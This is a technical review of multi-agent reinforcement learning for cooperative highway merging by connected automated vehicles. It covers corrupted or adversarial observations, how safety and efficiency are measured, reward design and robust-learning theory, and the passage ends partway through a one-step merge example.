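# Cooperative driving with corrupted observations: the safety of connected and automated vehicles trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning

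## Cooperative merging, learned driving policies and corrupted observations

A connected and automated vehicle (CAV) drives itself and exchanges data with other vehicles or roadside equipment by radio, which is called vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication. Where two streams of traffic meet, V2X lets CAVs adjust to one another before they come close. Researchers train CAVs to do this with multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Most training takes place in simulators that give every vehicle correct data about its neighbours, but real sensors make errors, radio messages arrive late or not at all, and attackers can send false ones. As a result, a vehicle that merges smoothly on correct data may brake for no reason or fail to brake when it should.

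The highway on-ramp is a common test case, partly because merging affects traffic. *A Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Coordination Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Nakka, Chalaki and Malikopoulos, 2021) cites figures attributing 40–80% of US congestion to recurrent bottlenecks such as merges, and 1.7% of fatal crashes to lane changes and merging.

### A merge with four vehicles

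In *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging*, Shi, Pei and colleagues (2025) study four CAVs approaching a junction where a one-lane ramp joins a one-lane main road. In one arrangement, vehicle 1 follows vehicle 2 on one road and has vehicle 4 ahead of it and vehicle 3 behind it on the other. All four must pass a set point without a collision. Their starting speeds vary between runs and some accelerate harder than others, which keeps the task from becoming trivial.

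On an ordinary road, the driver on the ramp normally has to yield, but the simulated vehicles have no such rule built in. When two of them would reach the junction together, training determines which one makes room. Nakka and colleagues started one CAV on each road at the same speed. The ramp vehicle slowed down, and sped up more strongly once the other had left the merging zone. Their scoring penalises whichever vehicle is further back for coming too close inside the merging zone, and nothing in it favours the main road as such.

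In the four-vehicle merge, each vehicle's observation is a list of 20 numbers, four about itself and four about each of up to four neighbours: the vehicle in front, the one behind, and the ones ahead and behind on the other road. The four numbers are a flag for whether the vehicle exists, its position along the road, its speed and its lane. For neighbours, the last three are relative to the observing vehicle, so a car 20 m ahead and 3 m/s slower appears as +20 and −3. If a neighbour is missing, its four numbers are all zero. The vehicle uses this list to compute a single output, its own acceleration.

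Other merging studies use different observations and actions. Nakka and colleagues limit the observation to six numbers: the position and speed of the vehicle itself, of the one ahead on its own road and of the one ahead on the other road. Teng, Li and Huang (2026), in *CARGO*, mix the CAVs with human-driven vehicles. Each CAV observes up to four of the nearest vehicles within 150 m and picks one of five manoeuvres (change lane left or right, accelerate, decelerate, keep speed). Ibork, Won and Das (2025), in *Z-Merge*, add a fixed roadside unit that collects reports from all vehicles and sends back the average speed and density of each zone of the merge and the queue lengths. Their vehicles can change lanes, set an acceleration between −4.5 and 2.6 m/s², or set a desired gap between 5 and 20 m.

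### Learning to drive by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a vehicle learns to drive by trial and error, typically in a simulator, instead of following hand-written rules. At each time step, the vehicle receives an observation, and a function called the policy, usually a neural network, turns it into an action. The simulator then advances the traffic by a fraction of a second and returns a number called the reward. An episode is one run from the starting positions to success, a collision or a time limit. Over many episodes, the learning algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Nakka and colleagues ran 15,000 episodes of at most 50 s each, in steps of 0.1 s, for a total of up to about 208 hours of simulated driving.

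The designer's wishes enter only through the reward. In the scheme of Nakka and colleagues, driving just under the speed limit earns a vehicle almost 1 point per step, and a gap of 0.4 m to the vehicle in front costs it 50. What the algorithm maximises is the return, the sum of rewards from now to the end of the episode, with later rewards counting less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

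The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) relates it to a time horizon. With steps of 0.1 s, a $\gamma$ of 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about 2 s. Training with a low $\gamma$ therefore does little to reward a driving policy for slowing down now to avoid a conflict five seconds away.

Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, alongside the policy network, which is then called the actor. The critic estimates the return that will follow from a given situation, or from a given action in that situation. During training, the algorithm reinforces actions that turn out better than the critic estimated. After training, the actor drives the vehicle without the critic.

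The standard model for several learning vehicles is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The true state $s$ consists of the positions and speeds of everyone on the road. All $N$ vehicles act at once, and their joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_N)$ changes the state to $s'$ with probability $T(s, a, s')$. Each vehicle $i$ receives only an observation $o_i$, which covers part of the state and may contain noise. Corrupting an observation changes what one vehicle receives but does not change the true state.

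Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, stresses that a policy for such a problem should normally use the history of observations. A policy that reacts only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse. In traffic, for example, a policy can detect a suspicious 6 m forward jump by a neighbour between two steps only if it has some record of the previous step.

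In the standard Dec-POMDP, all agents receive one shared reward. Driving studies often start from individual rewards and then mix them. Teng and colleagues add up the rewards of all CAVs into a team reward. Nakka and colleagues score each vehicle separately and give every vehicle a bonus if the whole group gets through. In *Safety Guaranteed Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Control* (Zhang, Ahmad and colleagues, 2023), adjustable weights set how much the speed, progress and safety of other vehicles count in a vehicle's own reward. The choice of reward determines how much a vehicle will give up for others. With a purely individual reward, a main-road vehicle gains nothing by opening a gap unless it would otherwise collide, whereas with a team reward it gains whatever the merging vehicle gains. However, a team reward also depends on other vehicles' actions, which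 makes it harder to find out which of a vehicle's own actions were good.

Learning together brings a second difficulty. Vehicles 2, 3 and 4 learn at the same time as vehicle 1, so the same action by vehicle 1 in the same situation can have a different result from one week of training to the next. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by giving the critic the actions of all agents as input. Once these actions are known, the next state depends only on them and the current state, whatever policies produced the actions, so the environment stays the same for the critic while the agents learn. The critic can have this information because training happens in a simulator, which records everything. Each actor still gets only its own observation, so every vehicle can drive by itself after training. The survey *Multi-Agent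 Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) describes this arrangement, called centralised training with decentralised execution, as the dominant model in current MARL. Execution is decentralised in that each vehicle makes its own decisions, but in the merging studies its observation often consists of what other vehicles have sent.

### MADDPG and MAPPO

Two algorithms of this type account for most of the experiments on corrupted observations in cooperative driving. The older one, multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG), comes from Lowe and colleagues. Its policies are continuous and deterministic, so the same observation always gives the same acceleration, and random noise is added to the actions during training so that the vehicles try different ones. Each agent has its own critic $Q_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, which estimates its return from all agents'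 actions and from $x$, usually all agents' observations. Training moves this estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next step. It then uses the critic to estimate whether the return would rise if vehicle $i$ accelerated slightly harder, and adjusts the policy accordingly. The algorithm stores old experience in a buffer and reuses it. Nakka and colleagues trained three CAVs at a time to merge, with 21 numbers as input to the critic and 6 to the actor, and later copied one trained actor into eight vehicles. Amato notes that MADDPG itself is no longer widely used, although its central idea has become very common. Shi and colleagues chose it for merging because it handles continuous control of speed.

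Multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO) builds on an algorithm for single agents, PPO, which Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). Its policies are usually random in a controlled way: the network gives each possible action a probability. After a batch of episodes the algorithm computes the advantage $A$ of each action, that is, how much better it turned out than the critic had estimated, and the ratio $\rho$ between the action's probability under the new policy and under the old one. It then maximises

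$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-c, 1+c)\,A\big),$$

which removes any gain from pushing $\rho$ further than $c$ from 1 in the direction that $A$ favours. With $c = 0.2$, a good action that had a probability of 0.30 brings no further gain in that round beyond 0.36. Small steps of this kind keep learning stable. (Most papers write $\epsilon$ for $c$. It has nothing to do with the $\epsilon$ that bounds observation errors below.) Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, gave the critic global information, let similar agents share one policy network and one reward, and did without a buffer of old experience. The result matched or beat more elaborate methods in most of their tests, all of them games or toy worlds. Zhang and colleagues use a version of MAPPO for driving.

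In their original form, both algorithms have policies that react to a single observation, which does little harm while that observation is correct and nearly complete. Amato also warns about critics that receive the true state without the agents' histories. Such a critic averages over everything an agent might have observed on the way to that state, so it assigns no value to actions that gather information. An example would be a vehicle with doubtful data slowing briefly to see what a neighbour does.

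### Kinds of corrupted observation

In early work on learned merging, Nakka and colleagues wrote that their CAVs rely on accurate information from one another and are therefore not robust to uncertainties. They left communication errors and delays to later research. Four years later, Shi and colleagues found that MARL studies of cooperative driving still rarely considered such faults.

An observation perturbation is any difference between the true observation and the one the policy receives. It is a fault if it arises by accident and an attack if someone causes it deliberately. The table sorts perturbations by form, where $o_t$ is the true value at time $t$.

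| Form | What the policy receives | Possible origins |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | $o_t$ plus an error that changes at every step | sensor noise, errors in estimating position from sensor data |
| Constant bias | $o_t$ plus the same error throughout | badly calibrated sensor, attacker |
| Gradual drift | $o_t$ plus an error that grows step by step | degrading position estimate, attacker who wants to avoid notice |
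| Lost data | nothing, so that software fills in zeros or the last known value | blocked sensor, weak radio link, jamming |
| Late data | the value from some time ago | busy radio channel, slow processing, attacker who replays old messages |
| Falsified data | any value the sender likes, including vehicles that do not exist | attacker |

The forms of corruption differ in how much a vehicle could do about them. Averaging over a few steps reduces random noise but does nothing against a constant bias. Comparing each observation with the previous one reveals a sudden shift but may miss drift. In Shi and colleagues' example of a sudden shift, a neighbour's reported position jumps forward by 6.0 m at once. In their example of drift, the reported position shifts by a further 1.0 m at every step while the reported speed rises by 0.40 m/s per step. Some designs write zeros for an absent neighbour.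 If the software also writes zeros when a message fails to arrive, the policy receives the description of an empty road.

The source of each observation determines which values go wrong together. In the design of Ibork and colleagues, a vehicle's own speed and acceleration come from onboard sensors, data on surrounding vehicles come by vehicle-to-vehicle radio, and zone averages come from the roadside unit. If the radio link fails, a vehicle loses the data on its neighbours but still has its own speed. A faulty sensor in one vehicle corrupts the data of every vehicle that receives its messages. In a zone with ten vehicles, one false report that is 10 m/s too high raises the average speed by only 1 m/s, but a fault in the roadside unit affects every CAV at once.

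### The additive error model

Most theory and many experiments reduce this variety to one formula. The observed value is the true value plus an error, and the error has a limit:

$$\hat{o} = o + e, \qquad -\epsilon \le e \le \epsilon .$$

The limit $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget, applies to each observed quantity separately, so a neighbour's position and speed can both be wrong by the full amount at once. Shi and colleagues apply errors only to a neighbour's relative position and relative speed. The simulator randomly draws one pair of vehicles at a time, and one vehicle in the pair misobserves the other. Existence flags, lanes and the vehicle's knowledge of itself stay correct. Zhang and colleagues likewise assume accurate data about the vehicle itself and bounded errors in the location and speed of all others.

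Suppose a vehicle is 20 m behind another and closing at 4 m/s, so that they will touch in 5 s if neither changes speed. If the budget allows errors of up to 6 m in position and 2 m/s in speed, the vehicle may observe a gap of 26 m closing at 2 m/s, which leaves 13 s, or a gap of 14 m closing at 6 m/s, which leaves 2.3 s. The first observation could lead it to carry on and the second to brake hard. Independent random errors seldom reach both limits at once in this way. An adversarial perturbation can do so every time, because an algorithm chooses it to do the most harm within the budget.

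Noise, bias and drift all fit the formula as long as they stay within the limit. Late data fit less well, because the error depends on speed as well as delay. If a neighbour's position report takes 0.2 s to arrive, it is out of date by 3 m at 15 m/s and by 6 m at 30 m/s. Lost messages and invented vehicles do not fit, because they change which vehicles appear in the list. The assumption that a vehicle knows its own position also matters more than it seems to. Ibork and colleagues compute the distances to neighbours and to the merging point from latitudes and longitudes. In a design like that, an error in the vehicle's own position shifts every distance in its observation at once.

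Shi and colleagues justify the limit by arguing that very large errors are easy to detect in practice and of little use for training. That seems right for sudden jumps, though it is less convincing for falsified data, because an attacker can invent a whole trajectory that obeys the laws of motion but is far from the truth.

### One error in a three-vehicle fleet

In a cooperative fleet, bad data in one vehicle can also affect the others. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with three vehicles near a merge. With correct observations, all three would hold their speed and pass in the order they had learned. But vehicle 1 receives a false position for vehicle 2 that makes yielding the sensible choice, so it brakes. Vehicle 3 has correct data, but it sees vehicle 1 slowing down in a situation where vehicle 1 kept going throughout training.

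Vehicle 3's next action is hard to predict because it was never trained to respond to this case. If it follows vehicle 1 and holds its speed as usual, the gap between them shrinks. If it brakes too, the delay spreads backwards through the traffic. It may also accelerate towards a gap that vehicle 1 is about to need. Each response can reduce safety or cause delay, and vehicle 1's mistake has by now changed the situation for vehicle 2 as well.

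The Dec-POMDP makes the mechanism precise. For vehicle 3, the probability of the next state given its own action is

$$P(s' \mid s, a_3) = \sum_{a_1, a_2} \pi_1(a_1 \mid o_1)\, \pi_2(a_2 \mid o_2)\, T(s, a, s'),$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the policies of the other two. Replace $o_1$ with $o_1 + e$ and this probability changes, although nothing has happened to $o_3$ or to vehicle 3's own policy. To vehicle 3, an error in vehicle 1's data looks the same as a vehicle 1 that drives by a different policy. This is the shifting environment that the centralised critic dealt with in training, and on the road there is no critic.

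Close coordination probably makes corrupted observations more dangerous. Vehicles that share one policy network, as in the MADDPG variant of Shi and colleagues and usually in MAPPO, train only with copies of themselves, and in standard training every copy receives correct data. They can pass with small gaps because each is predictable to the others. Lowe and colleagues described a related weakness in policies that overfit to the behaviour of other agents, mainly competitors, and fail when that behaviour changes. To address this, they trained several sub-policies per agent and drew one at random for each episode, so that no agent could rely on a single partner or opponent. This would help in a merge only if some sub-policies happened to brake the way a vehicle with false data does.

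## How safety and efficiency are measured in merging tests

The simulator records each vehicle's position and speed throughout a merge, along with which vehicles collided, which got through and how long they took. Researchers can compute a dozen measures of safety and efficiency from these data. Papers often use the same name for different measures, and a corrupted observation can worsen one measure while improving another.

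### Collisions and unfinished merges

The usual collision rate is a share of episodes:

$$C = \frac{\text{episodes with at least one collision}}{\text{episodes run}}$$

Teng and colleagues use this version and count a collision between any two vehicles. *IntNet* (2026), which tests communicating CAVs in merging and two other scenarios, counts only episodes in which a CAV collides. Ibork and colleagues report the share of CAVs that collide during a simulation. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), whose CAVs in *Trust-MARL* keep a running score of how cooperatively each neighbour behaves, report the share of merges that end in a collision. The same crash can produce different rates depending on the denominator. If two vehicles collide in a single test episode, the collision rate per episode is 100%, but the rate per vehicle is 50% with four vehicles on the road and 20% with ten.

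Regulators and companies mostly use measures based on distance driven. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, describe how California requires developers to report miles per disengagement, the distance driven between times when the automated mode switches off or the safety driver takes over. Some tests of safety filters also report collisions per kilometre, along with the number of times the filter intervened.

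Simulated crash rates are also easier to interpret per distance driven. At medium traffic density, vehicles using the method of Teng and colleagues had 8 crashes in 300 episodes (2.67%). With about seven vehicles on a 520 m road, those episodes contain at most 1,100 km of driving, so there was at least one crash per 140 km, roughly. This rate does not predict crashes on an open highway, because the task is deliberately hard, with all vehicles starting on the same 220 m of road and ramp at 20–30 m/s.

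Definitions of success rate also vary. Teng and colleagues count an episode as successful if no vehicles collide and every vehicle that started on the ramp merges. Ibork and colleagues count each ramp vehicle as successful if it joins the main road without colliding or stopping. *IntNet* uses an arrival rate, the share of episodes in which all CAVs reach their destinations.

Success and crash rates, as Teng and colleagues define them, do not add up to 100%, because in some episodes nobody crashed but at least one vehicle failed to merge before the run ended. At high traffic density, 64% of episodes ended this way with their own method, which had both the highest success rate (31%) and the lowest crash rate (4.7%). MAPPO succeeded in 12% of episodes, crashed in 11% and left 77% unfinished. A conventional planner, which repeatedly optimises the next few seconds using a model of the traffic,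 succeeded more often than MAPPO (19%) but crashed in 45% of episodes. Which of these two is better depends on how serious a stuck vehicle is compared with a crash.

Collision rate needs to be paired with a measure of progress, because a fleet that stops before the merge has no collisions. Ibork and colleagues compared Z-Merge with a method that only adjusts the gaps between vehicles. That method had the fewest collisions of all, involving at most about 0.1% of CAVs, but traffic averaged roughly 9 m/s on a road with a 32 m/s limit. When CAVs made up 60% of the traffic, 59% of ramp vehicles merged successfully, compared with 93% under Z-Merge. Counting collisions per kilometre rewards stopping less, because stationary vehicles add no distance.

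### Margins short of a collision

The collision rate excludes near misses, so researchers also measure how much room or time was left before a collision. For example, a follower might be driving at 25 m/s, 20 m behind the rear bumper of a leader driving at 20 m/s. The position of a vehicle's front is $x$, its speed is $v$, and the leader's length is $\ell$; $L$ stands for the leader and $F$ for the follower.

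| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | $g = x_L - x_F - \ell$ | 20 m |
| Time headway | $g / v_F$ | 0.8 s |
| Time-to-collision (TTC) | $g / (v_F - v_L)$ if the follower is faster, otherwise infinite | 4 s |
| Required deceleration | $(v_F - v_L)^2 / (2g)$ | 0.63 m/s² |
| Post-encroachment time | second vehicle's entry into the merging area minus first vehicle's exit | needs the whole run |

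The minimum gap is the smallest value that $g$ reaches in an episode. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) reviews these and many related measures. Hayward introduced TTC in 1972, and it is the most widely used measure, according to *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026). TTC assumes that both vehicles keep their present speed, so a car 5 m behind another, both at 25 m/s, has an infinite TTC although its headway is only 0.2 s.

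Because TTC is so often infinite, averaging it over a run makes little sense. Teng and colleagues average the minimum TTC from each episode. At low density their method reached 3.70 s, but that average includes the 2% of episodes that ended in a crash, and it is a poor guide to the most dangerous values. Their second TTC measure, the share of decision steps on which TTC is below a safety threshold, is better suited to those. Researchers must choose the threshold; Ibork and colleagues, for example, penalise a vehicle in training when its TTC is 1.2 s or less.

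Before two roads meet, neither vehicle is behind the other, so the simple formula does not apply. Post-encroachment time can be used instead. It is the time between the first car leaving the merging area and the second entering it, so it can only be computed afterwards. If the first car leaves at 12.0 s and the second enters at 13.1 s, the value is 1.1 s. *Real-World Evaluation of two Cooperative Intersection Management Approaches* (2024) used this measure at intersections, together with required deceleration and a two-dimensional form of TTC, and kept the most critical value over all vehicles and time steps in each scenario. For required deceleration, it assumed that all other vehicles suddenly braked at 3.4 m/s². The planner that moved traffic more efficiently did worse on both required deceleration and post-encroachment time, so some of its efficiency probably came from smaller safety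 margins.

Emergency braking is measured as the number of steps, vehicles or episodes in which deceleration exceeds a set limit. A related measure is the ratio of the required deceleration to the strongest braking the vehicle can manage. At 1 or above, braking alone cannot prevent the crash. In the example above, the ratio is 0.14 if the strongest braking is 4.5 m/s², the limit Ibork and colleagues set for their vehicles.

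Liu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Interaction-Aware Cooperative Control Strategy for Alleviating Mixed Traffic Congestion*, measure safety as the probability of a "safety-critical event", which can be a collision, emergency braking, close proximity or a low time-to-collision (TTC). Their tests force vehicles to merge where lanes end. With 30 vehicles and half the lanes closed, this probability was 20% both for traffic that included their trained CAVs and for purely human-driven traffic, but the traffic with CAVs had a 55% higher average speed. Because the measure pools all these events, it does not show whether collisions replaced close passes or the reverse.

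All of these formulas need the true positions and speeds. In the tests of Shi and colleagues, an adversary chose the errors and shifted a neighbour's position by 9.10 m on average. If the leader in the example appears 9 m further ahead than it is, the observed TTC is 29/5 = 5.8 s, although the true TTC is still 4 s. The adversary also shifted speeds by 3.46 m/s on average, and if the leader appears faster by that amount as well, the observed TTC rises to about 19 s. TTC computed from the observations would therefore make driving look safest where the policy was most badly misled. A simulator provides the true values, but with real vehicles someone has to measure them separately with a more accurate instrument.

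### Speed, delay and comfort

Shi and colleagues measure efficiency by the number of time steps all four vehicles take to pass the set point, which is about 17.5 without faults. Teng and colleagues measure merging time in seconds, from when the first ramp vehicle enters the acceleration lane until the last one has merged, and only in successful episodes. At high density, their method took 12.7 s and MAPPO took 13.0 s. These times are hard to compare because the first comes from 31% of the episodes and the second from 12%, presumably the easier ones. Average speed over all vehicles avoids this selection because it includes vehicles that never merge.

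Delay is the travel time $T$ minus the time the same trip would take on an empty road, that is, the distance $d$ divided by the free speed $v_0$:

$$D = T - d / v_0$$

Pan and colleagues report that on a 10 km highway with only CAVs, at their highest traffic level, travel time was 780 s under a fixed-rule method and 700 s under their own, a 10% cut. If every trip covers the full distance, it would take 333 s on an empty road at the desired 30 m/s. Delay, the travel time beyond those 333 s, then falls by 18%, from 447 s to 367 s.

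Throughput is the number of vehicles that pass a point per hour. It cannot exceed the number that arrive, so in light traffic even poor merging hardly lowers it. Queues reveal merging problems earlier. Ibork and colleagues define queue length as the number of consecutive vehicles moving at less than 2 m/s, and Liu and colleagues report the probability that a vehicle's speed falls below 3 m/s.

Comfort measures use acceleration or its rate of change, jerk:

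$$j = \frac{da}{dt}, \quad \text{in m/s}^3$$

In the same all-CAV traffic, Pan and colleagues reduced jerk from 1.5 to 0.8 m/s³. Ibork and colleagues plot the acceleration of selected vehicles against the comfortable (1.47 m/s²) and acceptable (2.12 m/s²) limits from research on passengers. Noisy observations in particular should increase jerk, because a policy that reacts to each new error alternates between braking and accelerating, even if its average speed and smallest gap barely change.

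Pan and colleagues also measured recovery time, which is how long main-road throughput took to return to 90% of its earlier value after they suddenly cut the share of CAVs in the traffic from 70% to 30%. Recovery took 410 s with their method and more than 1,000 s with the fixed rules. The same measure would suit a burst of false data, which they did not test.

### Three merging studies side by side

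| | Ibork and colleagues (Z-Merge) | Pan and colleagues (Trust-MARL) | Teng and colleagues (CARGO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | share of CAVs | share of merges | share of episodes |
| Success | share of ramp vehicles | none | share of episodes |
| TTC | in the training reward only | recorded, but no results given | average minimum; share of steps below threshold |
| Efficiency | average speed, queue length | travel time, throughput, recovery time | average speed, merging time |
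| Comfort | acceleration of selected vehicles | jerk | none |
| Traffic | 3,600 vehicles/h per main-road lane, 900 on the ramp | 300–900 vehicles/h in total | 4–10 vehicles per episode |

Similar collision rates can reflect different levels of safety, depending on whether they count vehicles or test runs. Z-Merge has a collision rate of 2.66% with 60% CAVs, Trust-MARL 2.5% with CAVs only, and CARGO 2.67% at medium density. The CARGO rate is the share of runs with a crash. If each crash involves two of about seven vehicles, about 0.8% of CARGO's vehicles collide, less than a third of the share in Z-Merge.

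Traffic levels differ between studies even more than the definitions do. In their heaviest traffic, Pan and colleagues send 720 vehicles per hour down a two-lane main road, a tenth of what Ibork and colleagues send down two lanes. Simulator settings also affect which crashes can occur. Liu and colleagues use SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator also used in the Z-Merge and Trust-MARL studies. They turn on a safety mode that keeps human-driven vehicles from colliding with one another, so every crash they record must involve a CAV.

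Some figures disagree even within a single paper. Pan and colleagues give 1.2% as their method's collision rate in one passage, but the table it refers to lists 1.2% as a reduction in collisions. For one of the methods that Ibork and colleagues compare with Z-Merge, the text gives a collision rate of 21.2%, while the table gives 6.3%. None of the three studies deliberately adds errors to the observations, so all their results are for the clean condition.

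### Return and the designer's weights

Many studies compare methods by their average return, which combines collisions and delay using weights that the designer chose. Suppose that each time step subtracts 1 point and each collision subtracts 50. A fleet that needs 17 steps and crashes in 10% of episodes then averages −17 − 5 = −22, the same as a fleet that needs 22 steps and never crashes. For the same driving, the first fleet would have the higher return if the collision penalty were 20, and the second would if it were 100.

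The reward of Ibork and colleagues can penalise a close neighbour more than a collision. The penalty for a collision is 1 point. The penalty for a neighbour in the target lane at a distance $D$ of 12 m or less is $12/D$ points, or 2 points for a car 6 m away. A squashing function then limits each term to between −1 and 1, which reduces the penalties to 0.76 for the collision and 0.96 for the car 6 m away. The weight on safety multiplies both, so changing it cannot reverse their order.

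Knox and colleagues found similar problems in rewards for single learning vehicles. They compared a drive that ends in a crash halfway with a car that stays parked. Of nine published reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave the crash the higher score. Knox and colleagues then asked how often a vehicle may crash before a reward function rates driving no better than staying parked. The answer is the success probability $p$ at which

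$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

If parking scores 0, a successful trip 100 and a crash −100, then $p$ is 0.5, so driving with one crash for every completed trip scores the same as parking. By a rough estimate from US accident data, even the strictest of the nine reward functions would score driving at least as high as parking for a vehicle that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver.

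Collision penalties are sometimes kept mild because a vehicle crashes constantly early in training, and a heavy penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better policy or gradually raising the penalty to its true value. A reward that suits training may not suit evaluation. When Shi and colleagues trained an adversary to lower the fleet's return, it did so mostly by causing delay, and the collision rate of standard MADDPG fell slightly. A reader judging safety by return alone would have concluded that the vehicles had become more dangerous.

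### Robustness to corrupted observations

The simplest measure of robustness is the change in a result when errors are added, such as the collision rate with errors minus the rate without them. This difference is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. In one comparison by Shi and colleagues, random errors raised the collision rate from 13.1% to 19.6% for standard MADDPG and from 2.4% to 10.4% for a policy with built-in fault detection. The rise was smaller for standard MADDPG (6.5 points against 8.0), but with errors it still crashed almost twice as often as the other policy.

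A worst-case measure takes the highest collision rate that any permitted error can cause:

$$C_{\text{worst}}(\epsilon) = \max_{|e| \le \epsilon} C(e)$$

Here $e$ is a sequence of errors, one for each time step. There are too many sequences to try them all, so researchers train an adversary to search for bad ones. The worst case it finds is a lower limit on the true worst case. The adversary has to train against the policy under test, since errors that mislead one policy may not affect another. It should also maximise the quantity of interest, because an adversary that minimises return, like the one above, may find the worst delay but miss the worst collision rate.

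Results also depend on chance in training. A random seed fixes the network's starting parameters and the traffic it trains on, and two seeds can produce policies of very different quality. Shi and colleagues trained each method with six seeds, but they ran their broadest comparison of fault types, the one quoted above, on the best policy of the six. That comparison shows what a method can achieve with some luck, but one needs the average and the spread across seeds to know what to expect from a single training run.

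With few seeds, even the spread of the results is uncertain. Teng and colleagues report a crash rate of 4.67 ± 2.89% at high density, from three seeds with 100 test episodes each. The only whole-number crash counts that fit these figures are 3, 3 and 8, so one seed had nearly three times as many crashes as each of the others. Three seeds are too few to show how unusual that is.

### How many episodes a low collision rate needs

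The better a policy becomes, the more episodes it takes to measure its collision rate. If the true rate is $p$ and episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no collision in $n$ episodes is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Episodes without a collision | Highest compatible collision rate |
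|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

A policy that passes 50 test merges without a scratch may therefore still crash in one merge out of 17.

The same limit applies to comparisons between methods. At low density, Teng and colleagues report a crash rate 14% lower than that of the best competing method, based on 6 crashes in 300 episodes (2.00%) against 7 in 300 (2.33%). Six crashes are consistent with any true rate between about 0.7% and 4.3%, so a second test could easily reverse the order of the two methods. At high density the counts are 14 and 32, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce if the episodes are independent.

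*Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control* (2026), a study with a single learning vehicle, tested each method in 1,000 merging episodes at each of three difficulty levels. A conventional planner and a version with a learned component both had no collisions at the two easier levels, so their true collision rates there are probably no higher than about 0.3%. At the hardest level, the planner collided in 12.2% of episodes and the learned version in 16.7%. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large with 1,000 episodes per method, but it could easily do so with 100.

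Comparing two methods, or clean and corrupted conditions, from the same starting positions makes differences easier to detect because easy and hard episodes affect both sides equally. Teng and colleagues tested all their methods on the same scenarios for this or a similar reason. Shared starting positions do not help when the crash rate is close to zero. Even 10,000 of their medium-density episodes without a crash would cover at most 36,000 km and rule out only crash rates above about one in 12,000 km.

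## Theory: what a policy can achieve when its observations may be false

An adversary like the one Shi and colleagues trained searches for errors that mislead one particular policy. Theoretical results for small games show how well any policy, however it was trained, could do against every error within the budget, and some of these results are discouraging.

### One vehicle and one adversary

The usual model for a single learning vehicle is the state-adversarial Markov decision process from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020). It extends the ordinary Markov decision process with a set $B(s)$ of observations that an adversary may present when the true state is $s$. If the true gap is 20 m and the adversary's budget is 6 m, $B(s)$ contains every gap from 14 to 26 m. The adversary knows $s$ and picks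 an observation $\hat s$ from $B(s)$. The vehicle acts on $\hat s$, but the next state and the reward depend on $s$. The model also applies when there is no attacker, because the adversary can represent the worst possible sensor error.

In a Dec-POMDP, observation errors follow fixed probabilities. Here they depend on the policy, because a different policy has different weak points. For a fixed policy $\pi$, the worst-case return from each state satisfies

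$$\tilde V_\pi(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V_\pi(s')\big].$$

Zhang, Chen and colleagues proved that applying this equation repeatedly converges to a single solution. They also proved that finding the worst adversary for a fixed policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which the adversary's actions are the false observations and its reward is the negative of the vehicle's reward. This result justifies training adversaries by trial and error. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) used it to develop a method that alternates between training the policy and training the adversary.

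Finding the best policy is harder. An ordinary finite decision process always has a policy that is best from every state and never needs to act at random. Neither property is guaranteed when an adversary can corrupt the observations. In a three-state example by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, the best policy for correct observations has an expected return of 100 from every state without the adversary and 0 with it. Choosing actions by coin toss gives an expected return of 50 in both cases.

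### A merge in one step

Even a merge with a single decision shows the problem. A ramp vehicle reaches a gap that is either open or closed. It receives a label, "open" or "closed", which an adversary may have swapped, and then goes or yields.

| | Gap open | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Go | +1 | −10 |
| Yield | −1 | 0 |

With correct labels, the vehicle goes when the gap is open and yields when it is closed, which scores +1 and 0. Now let $x$ be the probability that it goes after the label "open", and $y$ the probability that it goes after "closed". If the gap is open, the adversary picks the label that makes going less likely. If the gap is closed, it picks the one that makes going more likely. The worst-case scores are therefore

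$$V_{\text{open}} = 2\min(x,y) - 1, \qquad V_{\text{closed}} = -10\max(x,y).$$

The vehicle can achieve the highest possible $V_{\text{open}}$, 1, only by always going, whatever the label, which makes $V_{\text{closed}}$ −10. It can achieve the highest possible $V_{\text{closed}}$, 0, only by always yielding, which makes $V_{\text{open}}$ −1. No policy is best in both states, so the choice depends on how often each state occurs.

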